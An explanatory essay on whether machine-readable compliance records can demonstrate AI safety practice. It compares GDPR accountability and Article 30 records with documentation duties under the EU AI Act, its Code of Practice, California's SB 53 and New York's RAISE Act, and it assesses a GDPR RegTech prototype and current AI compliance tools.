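# Machine-readable compliance records as evidence of AI safety practice

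## The duty to demonstrate compliance in data protection and AI law

A compliance record is any stored account of what an organisation did to meet a rule, such as a written policy, a risk assessment or a test log. People write most of these records for other people to read. A record is machine-readable when a computer can process it without human help or loss of meaning, so that software can check it, compare it with last year's version and flag what is missing. Financial firms already send part of their regulatory reporting in this form. Since 2020 researchers have argued for doing the same with the records European privacy law requires. Records from companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, are an obvious next candidate, since these companies must now give regulators a growing number of documents about how they train, test and release their models.

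Whether machine-readable compliance records can prove that a developer works safely depends largely on what "prove" means. A record may have every field filled in using the correct format and still be false or incomplete. Even if it is true and complete, the practice it describes may be unsafe. Software is good at checking a record's form. The law of accountability, which developed in data protection, is mostly about whether the record is true and complete and whether the practice is safe.

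### The accountability principle in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its main duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A shop that runs a loyalty scheme is a controller, while the company that hosts the customer list on the shop's instructions is a processor, with lighter duties. Article 5(1) lists the principles a controller must follow, among them fairness, accuracy, collecting no more data than the purpose requires and keeping it no longer than necessary. Article 5(2), the accountability principle, makes the controller responsible for complying with these principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate that it does.

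Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree (2018), in *Demonstrably Doing Accountability in the Internet of Things*, divide this duty into a substantive part, putting the necessary measures in place, and a procedural part, showing the relevant people that the measures exist and work. The substantive part dates back at least to 1980, when guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) made controllers accountable. The GDPR added the explicit requirement to demonstrate compliance. A legal commentary, *Accountability (Article 5(2) GDPR)*, reaches the same view by comparing the GDPR with the directive it replaced.

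According to the Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *The accountability principle*, a controller must not only comply but also be able to prove its compliance at any time. This makes the controller responsible for showing compliance when a regulator inquires. A controller that handled every file properly but kept no record of doing so would fail this part of the duty.

Article 5(2) covers only the principles in Article 5(1). *Article 24 Responsibility of the controller* extends the duty to demonstrate compliance to the whole Regulation. The controller must take technical and organisational measures to comply and to be able to show that it complies, and must review them where necessary. The measures required depend on the nature of the processing and the risk to people.

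Article 30 makes this duty concrete by requiring controllers to keep a record of processing activities. The record must list the purposes of the processing, the kinds of people and data involved, the recipients, any transfers abroad and, where possible, the planned deletion dates and the security measures. Processors must keep a shorter record. Some smaller organisations are exempt, and the *Accountability* page of the EDPB, the joint body of EU privacy regulators, lists a 2025 opinion on a proposal to change this exemption. The record must be in writing, which includes electronic form, and the regulator can ask to see it. Article 30 specifies the record's contents but prescribes no layout or schema (a formal list of fields and the values each may take), so one firm can comply with a spreadsheet and another with a folder of text documents.

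The Article 30 record is not enough by itself. In *Documentation and accountability*, Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, also expects impact assessments for high-risk processing and records of international transfers, and tells organisations to regularly audit both the documents and the actions they record. In *Accountability obligation*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission treats an inventory of personal data as only a first step. The inventory covers how long the firm keeps the data, how secure it is and who else receives it.

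The law deliberately leaves open what counts as a sufficient demonstration of compliance. As Urquhart and colleagues recount, the EU's privacy regulators argued in 2010 that a general principle, applied case by case, would be more flexible than a fixed list of measures. As a result, there is no set form that a good account must take. Their paper comes closest to an answer when it cites the political scientist Charles Raab, who compares giving an account to telling a story. At the simplest level, an organisation reports what it did, and a file on a server, however well structured, does no more than this. A more demanding regime adds ways to question the story and lets the people affected offer their own. The most demanding also punishes an organisation whose account is poor or missing.

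The success of data protection law is also less settled than those who borrow from it sometimes assume. The journal article *All Talk, No Action* (2022) argues that accountability, as the GDPR implements it, has failed to increase controllers' responsibility or to make the law properly risk-based. The article still accepts that the principle reinforces the GDPR's other obligations. On that view, a duty to demonstrate compliance is about as useful as the substantive rules it is attached to. This matters for AI, where those rules are newer and vaguer.

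### Records, attestations and evidence

Compliance staff often use "record", "attestation" and "evidence" interchangeably, but the words mean different things. Suppose hygiene rules require a restaurant to keep its fridge at or below 5°C. A sheet on the fridge door with a date, time and temperature in each row is a record. If the manager signs a line at the bottom stating that the fridge stayed within the limit all month, that line is an attestation, which is a signed statement that something is the case. A machine can make one too, such as a thermometer that signs its own readings. Evidence is anything that gives a doubtful inspector good reason to believe that the food was cold.

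A record therefore serves as evidence for somebody, and the same temperature sheet can be good or bad evidence depending on how it was filled in. Thirty rows in different handwriting and inks, with one bad reading and a note of the repair, are fairly good evidence. If all thirty readings are identical and were written in one pen on the last day of the month, the sheet is almost worthless as evidence, even though it is perfectly formed. The signature adds something in both cases, mainly because the manager now has something to lose if the statement is false. A reading from the inspector's own thermometer adds more, but only about the day of the visit.

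Even if every reading on the sheet is accurate, the food may be unsafe, because the temperature limit may be too high for the raw fish on the bottom shelf.

### What developers of frontier models must document

The EU's AI Act regulates both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A high-risk system is a product for a sensitive use, such as remote biometric identification, or a safety component of a regulated product. A general-purpose model is one on which others build many products. Frontier models are general-purpose models, regardless of what anyone later builds on them.

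The two sets of duties now have different start dates. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, chiefly because the technical standards were late. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. Those have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

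The current text of the European Commission's *Article 53* sets the baseline duties for every provider, the Act's term for a company that places a model on the EU market. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this documentation to the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory unit for AI) or national authorities on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

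Only that last document has a compulsory template, which fixes the headings but does not by itself make the result machine-readable. The Article also empowers the Commission to set calculation methods so that documentation becomes "comparable and verifiable". This power covers two entries in particular, the computing resources and energy used for the model, and there is no equivalent for the results of safety tests.

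Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* notes that this threshold is under review. Providers of these models must evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

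The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted for the Commission, describes how to do all this. One of its vice-chairs keeps an unofficial copy online (Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code gives rise to several documents of quite different kinds.

The Model Documentation Form gathers the Article 53 information into separate fields and marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. It is the closest thing in the Code to a schema. Under the Code, signatories "may choose to complete" the form or may document the same information in another way, although the overview on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the form as mandatory. Signatories must keep superseded versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release, check the documentation for quality and integrity,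 and protect it from unintended alterations.

The Safety and Security Framework applies only to models with systemic risk. In this company-wide document, the developer explains how it will assess risks, which capability levels will trigger which safeguards, and who is responsible. The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework within five business days of its approval. At least once a year, the developer must assess both whether the Framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the Framework, noting any departures and the reasons for them. The Model Report applies the Framework to a particular model. It goes to the AI Office by the time the model is released and mainly contains the developer's justification for treating the remaining risk as acceptable.

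Measure 10.1 of the Code also requires signatories to keep track of their processes, measures and key decisions on systemic risk "for the purpose of evidencing adherence". This is the closest the Code comes to the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance. Yet signatories need not hold the material in one medium or place, and may compile it once the AI Office asks. An official who receives the finished file cannot tell from the file alone whether its contents were written earlier or only after the request. In a recital on incidents, the drafters recognised this difficulty and explained that relevant information should be tracked beforehand because it may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns that something went wrong.

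California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, as the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The statute, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European one, so the developer of a model that falls between the two may have to assess its risks under EU law but have no duties under SB 53.

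Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of the models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. A developer may redact what it publishes, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

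The legislature's findings at the start of SB 53 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the operative sections do not standardize the reports. They list topics to cover, require publication on the developer's website, and allow the same information to appear in a longer document such as a system card, the report that companies already publish with a new model. Incident reports come closest to having a fixed set of fields: a date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use.

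New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, now largely follows the Californian pattern. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The office that will oversee the law is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already receives regulatory data from banks and insurers. Illinois has gone further, with a law that brings in outside auditors.

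| Instrument | Who documents | What | For whom | Prescribed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 30 | Controllers and processors | Processing activities | Regulator, on request | Written or electronic; no layout |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation; information for integrators; training-content summary | Authorities on request; companies building on the model; the public | Template for the training summary only |
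| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Adversarial tests; serious incidents | AI Office; national authorities for some incidents | None |
| Code of Practice | Signatories | Model documentation; for systemic risk also the Framework, Model Report and proof of adherence | AI Office; companies building on the model, in part | Optional form; otherwise required contents only |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more from large ones | Framework; transparency report; internal-use summaries; incidents | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Required contents only |
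| RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | Framework; incidents | The public; the state | No data format |

### How far the analogy with the GDPR goes

The European rules on AI use much the same method as the GDPR. Both require the regulated company to document its own compliance, keep that record current and hand it over when asked. The requirements increase with risk, and they mostly prescribe what the record must contain and leave its form to the company. An argument for turning GDPR records into structured data therefore largely applies to AI documentation too, at least as far as form is concerned.

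The AI Act also uses the verb "demonstrate", but the duties it describes are limited. Article 11 requires technical documentation to demonstrate that a system meets the Act's requirements. This resembles accountability under the GDPR, but it applies to high-risk systems and so will not bind anyone before December 2027. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider of general-purpose models may rely on a code of practice. Once a European harmonised standard exists, the provider may follow that instead and be presumed to comply. A provider that does neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

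The AI Act has no general accountability principle for frontier models. A provider has something to show on every route to compliance, but each of the Act's paragraphs on demonstrating compliance covers only the obligations in its own article, whereas Article 24 of the GDPR covers the whole regulation. The Code is also limited as evidence. The Commission and the member states have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but the recitals of the European Union's Digital Omnibus deny codes any presumption of conformity, and the Code's opening states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

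The two American statutes don't impose a duty to demonstrate compliance either. California's SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It does not require the developer to be able to prove that it follows the framework. A European privacy regulator with doubts can tell a controller to show its compliance, and a controller with nothing to show is already in breach, whereas a Californian official with the same doubts has to find a false or misleading statement.

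The GDPR also lets individuals demand to see the data a controller holds about them and have errors corrected. Each request is a small test of whether the controller's records are accurate. Nobody is in a comparable position to check the records of a training run. The Code partly fills this gap, mainly through independent evaluators with access to the model, and SB 53 protects employees who report dangers. Both depend on a few people who are in a position to notice problems and willing to report them.

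Data protection law and AI law differ most in what has to be shown. Some data protection requirements, such as fairness, call for judgement, but much of a controller's account consists of facts it decided itself, such as what data it collects, why, and how long it keeps it. A frontier developer has to justify a conclusion about what a model might do when other people use it, and it judges that conclusion against risk criteria it set itself. The Code requires those criteria to include a safety margin, partly because tests may not reveal everything a model can do. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with a framework that the developer wrote. A complete and truthful record of such compliance would establish that the company kept its commitments, but not whether they were the right ones.

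## The RegTech case for reporting compliance as data

The GDPR leaves the layout of compliance records to each organisation, so a regulator checking many records may have to read each one in a different format. Financial firms faced many new rules after the 2008 crisis and invested in RegTech (regulatory technology), which is software that helps a firm comply with regulation and monitor and report its compliance. In *Design Challenges for GDPR RegTech*, Ryan, Crane and Brennan (2020) argued that the same approach would help organisations meet the GDPR's accountability principle. Ryan knew the problem from his work as a data protection officer, the person who monitors an organisation's compliance with the GDPR and advises it.

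### How the argument works

A large organisation processes personal data in many departments and through outside suppliers, and this processing keeps changing. The data protection officer mostly learns about it by asking people to fill in questionnaires or update spreadsheets, and the answers start to go out of date as soon as the officer files them.

Yet the organisation's computers already hold much of what the officer wants to know. The GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to answer a person who asks for a copy of their data. An officer can ask the customer service team whether it meets this deadline and write down "yes". A program can instead read the date of each request and reply from the team's system, report that, say, 188 of 200 replies went out on time, and list the 12 late ones. It can repeat the check every night with almost no extra work. The result does not depend on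 the team's opinion of its own performance, and anyone who doubts it can look up the cases.

Ryan and colleagues wanted organisations to work this way across the whole GDPR. Software would collect data from every relevant part of the organisation, compare it with what the law requires, and produce machine-readable reports. It would also suggest corrections and help trace the cause of a failure. If all organisations used the same terms, an officer could compare one organisation's results with another's, and a regulator could query them directly instead of relying on a slow outside certifier.

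The argument holds only if many of the facts a regulator cares about are dates, counts and lists that the organisation's systems already hold and that everyone describes in the same terms. It does not require software to decide whether the organisation obeys the law. For such facts, reporting the data directly seems better than filling in a questionnaire. The argument is weaker for a requirement such as collecting no more data than necessary, because someone has to judge what is necessary and no system stores the answer.

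### The gaps in GDPR software

In 2020, organisations could choose from 263 privacy software vendors in ten product categories, according to International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) figures used by Ryan and colleagues. Data mapping, which traces where personal data goes inside an organisation, had the most vendors (117), followed by tools for managing assessments (105). Only 30 offered website scanning, which lists the cookies a site uses. Most vendors covered three categories or fewer (the ten category counts add up to 735, or about 2.8 per vendor), so an organisation that wanted the full range had to buy from several companies and get their products to work together.

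This was often difficult because many of the products lacked interoperability, meaning they could not exchange records and interpret them the same way. They had no standard API (application programming interface, a defined way for one program to request data from another) and no common report format, so an organisation could not easily combine the output of its consent tool with that of its breach tool to get an overall picture.

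Ryan and colleagues found three other weaknesses. Vendors had published neither their methods nor any evidence that their products were useful or measured compliance correctly. The products relied on manual or semi-automated assessments, which took a lot of expert labour and allowed subjective judgements, although organisations were producing more and more operational data that could have replaced these assessments. Each vendor had also built its product on its own interpretation of the GDPR, without the regulator's input.

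These judgements are about the market as a whole. They did not include published tests of each product, so 263 is the number of vendors, not the number that failed. The weaknesses also need different remedies. A common format would help with interoperability, but it would not make unvalidated scores more reliable.

Maturity models grade an organisation on a scale. One from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants had 73 criteria and five levels, from "ad hoc" to "optimized", but it predated the GDPR. Like the commercial software, these models needed experts to fill them in. Regulators' checklists also had to be completed manually and were rather general, but their questions came from the body that enforces the law, which made a checklist a sensible starting point for a prototype.

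### Four success factors from finance

The same researchers then reviewed 12 much-cited publications on RegTech to find out why it had worked in finance. Ryan (2026) again gives four success factors in *ERoPA*, a doctoral thesis that brings together the later work.

The first factor is data governance. A firm has to know what data it holds, where it is, who is responsible for it and how good it is before software can do anything useful with it. The second is automation. For example, a bank's software can flag a suspicious deposit to a compliance officer when an inattentive employee might have missed it. The third is interoperability, which requires firms and software makers to agree on what their terms mean. The last is a proactive regulator that helps design digital reporting and then uses the results, as some financial regulators have done.

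Ryan found that ten of the 12 publications treat the regulator's role as a success factor, while only three mention common standards. He concludes that RegTech could not have happened without regulators who helped make regulation digital. He separately reviewed 23 publications on automating GDPR compliance and found that only two, both of which he wrote with Crane and Brennan, gave the regulator a significant role.

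Finance also had a head start because a payment is a structured record from the moment a customer makes it, whereas personal data may sit in an email, a paper file or a camera recording. In a 2019 IAPP survey that Ryan cites, 45% of organisations still mapped their data with spreadsheets, email and conversations, and only about 10% used a vendor's privacy software for it. Such organisations would have to do the governance work first, which is probably the most expensive part.

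The four factors match the weaknesses of GDPR software fairly well, except that none of them would by itself produce evidence that a good compliance score correlates with good practice.

### The prototype, step by step

Ryan and colleagues started from the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Self-Assessment Checklist*, which has 54 questions in eight sections. Nearly all are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the organisation has a documented policy for access requests and whether it can restore access to personal data promptly after an incident.

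The researchers turned the checklist into an open-source evaluation tool that calculates the percentage of requirements met in each section and overall. An unnamed organisation then filled it in every month for six months. The top layer of the results shows the overall score and how it has changed from month to month, the middle layer shows the eight section scores, and the bottom layer lists the questions the organisation failed. The data protection officer can start with a low section score, find the failed questions behind it and ask the people responsible to fix the problems.

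In the data breach section, for example, the organisation scored 50%. It did not regularly review its plans and procedures, did not fully document all breaches, and had no procedures for cooperating with suppliers and other partners when a breach occurred.

The table below gives the published score for each section of the regulator's checklist and the number of questions in that section. The last column gives the number of "yes" answers that would produce each score if the organisation had answered every question.

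| Section | Questions | Published score | "Yes" answers implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 6 | 67% | 4 |
| Data subject rights | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Accuracy and retention | 7 | 100% | 7 |
| Transparency | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| Other controller obligations | 6 | 83% | 5 |
| Data security | 7 | 100% | 7 |
| Data breaches | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| International transfers | 7 | 100% | 7 |
| Total | 54 | 82% | 42 |

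### What a score of 82% means

Ryan and colleagues report a total of 82% but do not explain how they calculated it. The plain average of the eight section scores is 80%, and counting every question equally gives 42 out of 54, or 78%. They may have left out questions that did not apply. For instance, if only five of the ten questions on data subject rights applied and the organisation met two of them, the total would be 40 out of 49, or 82%.

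A difference of a few percentage points hardly matters to an officer who uses the same formula every month, but it would matter to a regulator who compared organisations or set a threshold. With a pass mark of 80%, the same section scores would make this organisation fail by one method, just reach the mark by another and pass comfortably by the published figure. Organisations that report a score as data would therefore have to include its formula and a list of the questions they left out.

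The more serious problem is that a high total can hide a low score in one area. The organisation scored 82% overall but only 40% on data subject rights, the section about people's rights to see their data, have it corrected or deleted, and object to its use. The GDPR has no pass mark, and a perfect score for security does not make up for ignoring a request for deletion. Similarly, if a developer of frontier models scored itself in eight areas, full marks for cybersecurity and incident reporting could keep its total high even if it had never tested the model for its most dangerous capability.

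A regulator can still learn from such a total. If the questions and formula stay the same, a sudden fall is a good reason to ask what happened, and the section scores show where to start. Ryan and colleagues published the section scores alongside the total, so their tool would not mislead an officer who looked at all three layers. The risk is that the regulator or the board sees only the total.

Even the perfect scores need careful interpretation, because the regulator wrote the checklist to help organisations prepare for the GDPR, not to grade them. Four of the seven questions on international transfers are factual, including whether the organisation sends data outside Europe and who receives it. The web version has yes and no boxes even under "Who is the transfer to?" If "yes" counts as compliant, an organisation earns points for transferring data, and one that keeps all its data in Europe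 loses points unless someone marks the questions as not applicable.

The section on other controller obligations has a similar flaw. One question is whether organisations without a data protection officer have documented why they have none, and another is about reporting lines for organisations with an officer. No organisation can truthfully answer "yes" to both, so one that has an officer and meets every other requirement scores five out of six, or 83%, unless the tool leaves out the question that does not apply. The sample organisation had an officer and scored exactly 83%, though this may be a coincidence, since Ryan and colleagues do not list the failed question. Software that only checked whether every question had an answer would not detect the flaw.

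The scores also depend on one another, which a total does not reflect. The organisation gave itself 100% for data security while admitting that it did not fully document its breaches. Without a complete list of breaches, neither the organisation nor a regulator can easily tell how well the security measures work.

### What the prototype tested

The organisation supplied all the answers itself, and the tool could not check them. Monthly answers show a trend, but an upward trend may mean either that practice improved or that the person filling in the form became more generous.

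Ryan and colleagues wrote that taking data directly from operational systems would remove the subjective input, but they left that step for later. They also planned to describe the results using the Data Privacy Vocabulary and a standard vocabulary for representing measurements over time. Both are published sets of defined terms that give the fields of a record a shared meaning. The prototype they tested used neither vocabulary, and they describe no exchange of results with a second organisation or a regulator, so their test did not cover interoperability.

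The prototype made progress on two of the weaknesses the paper lists. It used a regulator's questions instead of a vendor's interpretation, and its makers published how it worked, apart from the formula for the total score. It still relied on manual answers, and nobody compared the scores with an independent assessment of the organisation. The experiment showed that an organisation can score itself cheaply and repeatedly and find things to fix. The paper's conclusion that a RegTech approach can enable an organisation to meet the accountability principle goes well beyond this result.

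### The later research

After 2020 the researchers concentrated on the Article 30 record of processing activities. *Demonstrating GDPR Accountability with CSM-ROPA* (Ryan and Brennan, 2021) sets out a common model for this record, with defined terms for its contents. Ryan's thesis describes how the model developed from a comparison of 17 templates that regulators had published. The templates had between 12 and 43 fields, and a record that satisfied all of them needed 47 different concepts. Regulators enforcing the same article had not agreed on what a complete record contains, so software could only check a record for completeness against a particular regulator's template.

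Ryan and his co-authors then wrote a specification for exchanging these records between departments, suppliers, officers and regulators. Ryan tried the whole system at a large organisation he calls Upsilon. He exported the organisation's records from its privacy software as a spreadsheet, matched the columns to the shared terms and loaded the result into a database. Rules checked whether mandatory fields had values, and queries searched for gaps such as records with no stated legal basis for using the data. The database held 246 records from three companies and listed 75 outside processors.

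The Upsilon trial went further than the 2020 prototype because it used real records and the shared terms, and it included a simplified case in which a supplier submitted its own record. It also showed that two organisations can use the same vocabulary and still structure the same information differently, which makes it harder to build tools that work for both. Ryan noted that Upsilon's existing software could already find records that lacked a legal basis. He also lists as limitations that the trial took place in a test environment and at only one organisation.

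Ryan then compared the system with what the UK's data protection regulator expects of such records. One expectation is that an organisation keeps its map of personal data up to date and makes someone responsible for doing so. Ryan rated this as fully met because every entry names its publisher and includes dates. Those fields help an officer find old entries, but they cannot show that a recent entry is correct. He rated another expectation, that the organisation collects only the data it needs, as partly met because the records might lack the necessary detail.

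Accuracy seems to be the bigger problem in practice. The Irish regulator inspected the records of 30 organisations in 2022 and commonly found records that were inaccurate, out of date or short on detail. Of the 43 data protection professionals Ryan surveyed that year, only about 10% agreed that their organisation's record was accurate, and about 20% that it was up to date. He recruited them through professional networks and LinkedIn, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but they had little reason to understate the quality of their own work.

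Ryan blames much of this on manual record-keeping. Automation should help with entries that go out of date because nobody remembers to change them, but it will not help much if departments don't care. About 60% of those surveyed reported a lack of commitment to the record in their organisation. One of the five experts who assessed the Upsilon trial thought exchanging records might not overcome this indifference inside an organisation, but could work better with suppliers, whom a customer can require to take part.

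Respondents to the survey also chose which exchange of information would benefit most from an electronic record. About two thirds chose the one between an organisation's departments and its data protection officer, only 7% chose the one with the regulator, and nobody chose the one with auditors. The people who would use these systems mainly want help running their own organisations, whereas the case for RegTech in 2020 rested on demonstrating compliance to others.

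The thesis claims less than the 2020 paper. Ryan limits its scope to using records to demonstrate compliance and excludes verifying that the organisation complies. He concludes that an electronic record supports accountability but does not make an organisation compliant.

### Certification, exemptions and regulators by 2026

In 2020 Ryan and colleagues hoped that RegTech might make up for the failure of GDPR certification, in which an approved body assesses and certifies an organisation's data protection practice. At the time the EU had not approved any such body. Ryan's later thesis counts six but finds no evidence that any of them offers an automated way to demonstrate compliance. Organisations still gather most of the evidence by hand, which is a particular burden for small ones.

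EU lawmakers have moved to reduce the number of organisations that must keep an Article 30 record. The existing exemption covers organisations with fewer than 250 employees, except in certain cases. The EDPS (2025), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, summarised a proposal that would raise the limit to 750 employees and require organisations below it to keep a record only for processing likely to result in a high risk to people. The Cyprus News Agency's *Συμφωνία Συμβουλίου ΕΕ* reported that negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on the wider package on 9 June 2026. A further set of GDPR amendments was still heading into negotiations in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

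EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, objected that raising the limit would change the logic of the GDPR, which protects people whatever the organisation's size. The regulators, the EDPB and the EDPS, were more favourable in a joint statement. Although they called the record a useful tool for complying with other duties and asked why the limit should be 750 rather than the 500 first considered, they welcomed the greater freedom for smaller organisations to choose how they comply. RegTech requires organisations to give up some of that freedom and describe their processing in the same way.

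The accountability principle would still apply to the exempted organisations, so they would need a way to show that they comply, but they would have less reason to invest in a standard record. The record-keeping duty would remain for large organisations and high-risk processing, where a regulator has most to gain from searchable data.

No European data protection authority appears to have set up a system for receiving these records as structured data. Ryan's list of his research's practical effects includes only one data protection authority, Jamaica's, which has introduced an automated system for working with such records under a law modelled on the GDPR. A Norwegian software company also uses parts of the approach, and the research led to a project for an international standard on records of processing. Ryan presented the work to a European Commission unit but does not report that the Commission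 adopted it.

An authority in the EU can receive an electronic file, but to use it as data, it would need software that can process the fields and, ideally, the same fields from every organisation. Both are lacking, so Ryan's system stores the record as linked data and converts it back into a regulator's own template on request.

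## Whether AI compliance tools repeat the gaps in GDPR software

The GDPR software that Ryan and colleagues reviewed in 2020 could not easily exchange records, relied on answers entered by hand, followed each vendor's own reading of the law, and came with no published evidence that it worked. Companies subject to AI law can now choose from a similar range of products. Governance platforms such as Credo AI, Modulos and VerifyWise keep a register of a company's AI systems and store assessments and evidence for each one. Free online checkers estimate which AI Act duties apply to a system. Other products include documentation templates, catalogues of controls (the specific safeguards an organisation says it applies), and tools that use a language model to assess whether a system complies.

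Two recent surveys cover much of this market. In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) compared ten commercial governance platforms, whose published prices ran from $799 to about $29,500 a month. They had built a cheaper rival, so they had some interest in finding gaps. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 checkers and examined 12 closely. The most popular checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

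### Export formats and APIs

APIs are easier to find among AI compliance tools than they were among GDPR tools. *Credo AI SDK 1.2* (Tripathi, 2026) describes an August 2026 release that lets a customer's programs submit evidence to the platform as well as read it, and export the governance activity log as JSON or CSV. Modulos also offers an open API.

JSON and CSV mark where each field begins and ends, but they don't define what the field means. If one platform exports "status: implemented" and another exports "state: 3", software can read both files but can't tell whether they agree. The Credo AI announcement names no shared schema or vocabulary. Credo AI does let customers add their own fields, such as a risk tier, which makes the data more useful to each customer but harder to compare with anyone else's.

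*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) states that Credo AI, Modulos and VerifyWise each produce evidence in their own format. The lead author works for a company that makes a competing tool, but what Credo AI publishes about its exports is consistent with the claim.

Some smaller vendors export a standard format. GLACIS's *Export & Reports* documents an API request that returns a customer's controls and their status in OSCAL, a family of formats from the US standards agency NIST for security controls and the results of assessing them. TruthVouch's *OSCAL Export Format* describes a similar export in JSON or XML. The GDPR products of 2020, by contrast, had no common report format.

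A common format helps a regulator only if the files also refer to the same controls. One vendor might divide the AI Act's duty of human oversight into three controls and another into seven. Both could export valid OSCAL, but nobody could compare the results without first matching the controls by hand. When Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried to extend OSCAL to AI, they found no OSCAL catalogue for the AI Act.

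Answers given for one law may not carry over to another, even within a single product. On four of the platforms that Yang and colleagues studied, including Credo AI and VerifyWise, users fill in a separate questionnaire for each law. Modulos instead advertises one library of controls for all the laws and standards it supports. Some of the free checkers produce a downloadable report, while others only show the result on screen.

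### Manual answers

Eight of the 12 checkers are questionnaires. Tao and colleagues found no checker among the 12 that tests whether a user's input is complete or consistent before drawing a legal conclusion from it. A developer who misunderstands "biometric identification" gets the wrong result without warning, and one who wants a milder result can change the answers until the tool gives it.

The paid platforms have moved further from this model. According to Yang and colleagues, OneTrust, OpenLayer and Vanta build compliance checks into automated technical workflows. They also report that Modulos runs scheduled tests of fairness, performance and drift (a gradual change in a system's behaviour or data) and files the results as evidence. In 2020, Ryan and colleagues had left this step for later. These checks need a system to scan or test, so they miss the decisions a company makes before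 building one.

An API does not necessarily remove manual input. Credo AI's API accepts free text as well as numbers and metrics. If an employee types "yes, we review this quarterly" into another program that sends it to the API, the evidence arrives automatically but is just as subjective as if the employee had typed it into Credo AI directly.

Templates depend on people even more. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides three open-source templates, for data, models and applications, that follow the AI Act's documentation requirements. The templates are plain-text Markdown files that developers can keep next to their code and track version by version. One worked example documents a set of customer photos labelled by skin tone. A reader quickly learns that most of the customers have light skin and that a product built on the data may work less well for others. Software could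 confirm that the section containing this warning exists, but would have trouble extracting the warning.

Lucaj and colleagues revised the templates after interviewing 15 people, mostly from industry. All but the two legal researchers were unaware of the Act's documentation requirements. Several worried that the templates were too long, and some developers did not see why they should record details such as hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). Judging by the interviews, developers would mostly record what their tools generate while they code. The team designed the templates so that companies could automate them, but concedes that such thorough documentation takes time and may be hard to keep up.

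### Vendors' readings of the law

Vendors of AI compliance tools have more official material to work from than one might expect with such a new law. They can copy from the training-content template and the Code of Practice's documentation form, and the European Commission runs one of the 12 checkers.

The compliance checkers still read the law differently. The AI Act's ban on real-time remote biometric identification concerns law enforcement in public places, and TRAIL's checker limits its question to that use. The TÜV Risk Navigator has a broader option, "real-time biometric identification", and classifies any system as prohibited once the user selects it. A private company with a lawful system of this kind has to tick "none of the practices mentioned" to continue, which is untrue on the checker's own wording. Tao and colleagues ranked the TÜV Risk Navigator among the three strongest checkers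 for its features, so a tool with strong features can still get the law wrong.

Ten of the 12 checkers cover the articles on prohibited and high-risk uses, but only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A few questions can establish whether a system screens job applicants, but it takes documents, logs and test results to establish whether its maker manages risk properly. The Commission's own checker doesn't cover Articles 9 to 15 either, so vendors have to interpret them on their own.

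Technical standards should eventually narrow the differences, but they are late. In the meantime, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, found no complete mapping from the Act's high-risk duties to practical checks, so they wrote one. It divides the duties into 11 groups and lists controls and tests for each. Under human oversight, for example, an assessor confirms that an operator can take over at any time and that tamper-evident logs record what the system does. The paper cites a manual from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, for the log requirement. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that the duties could be divided in other ways, so two careful vendors could still produce different lists.

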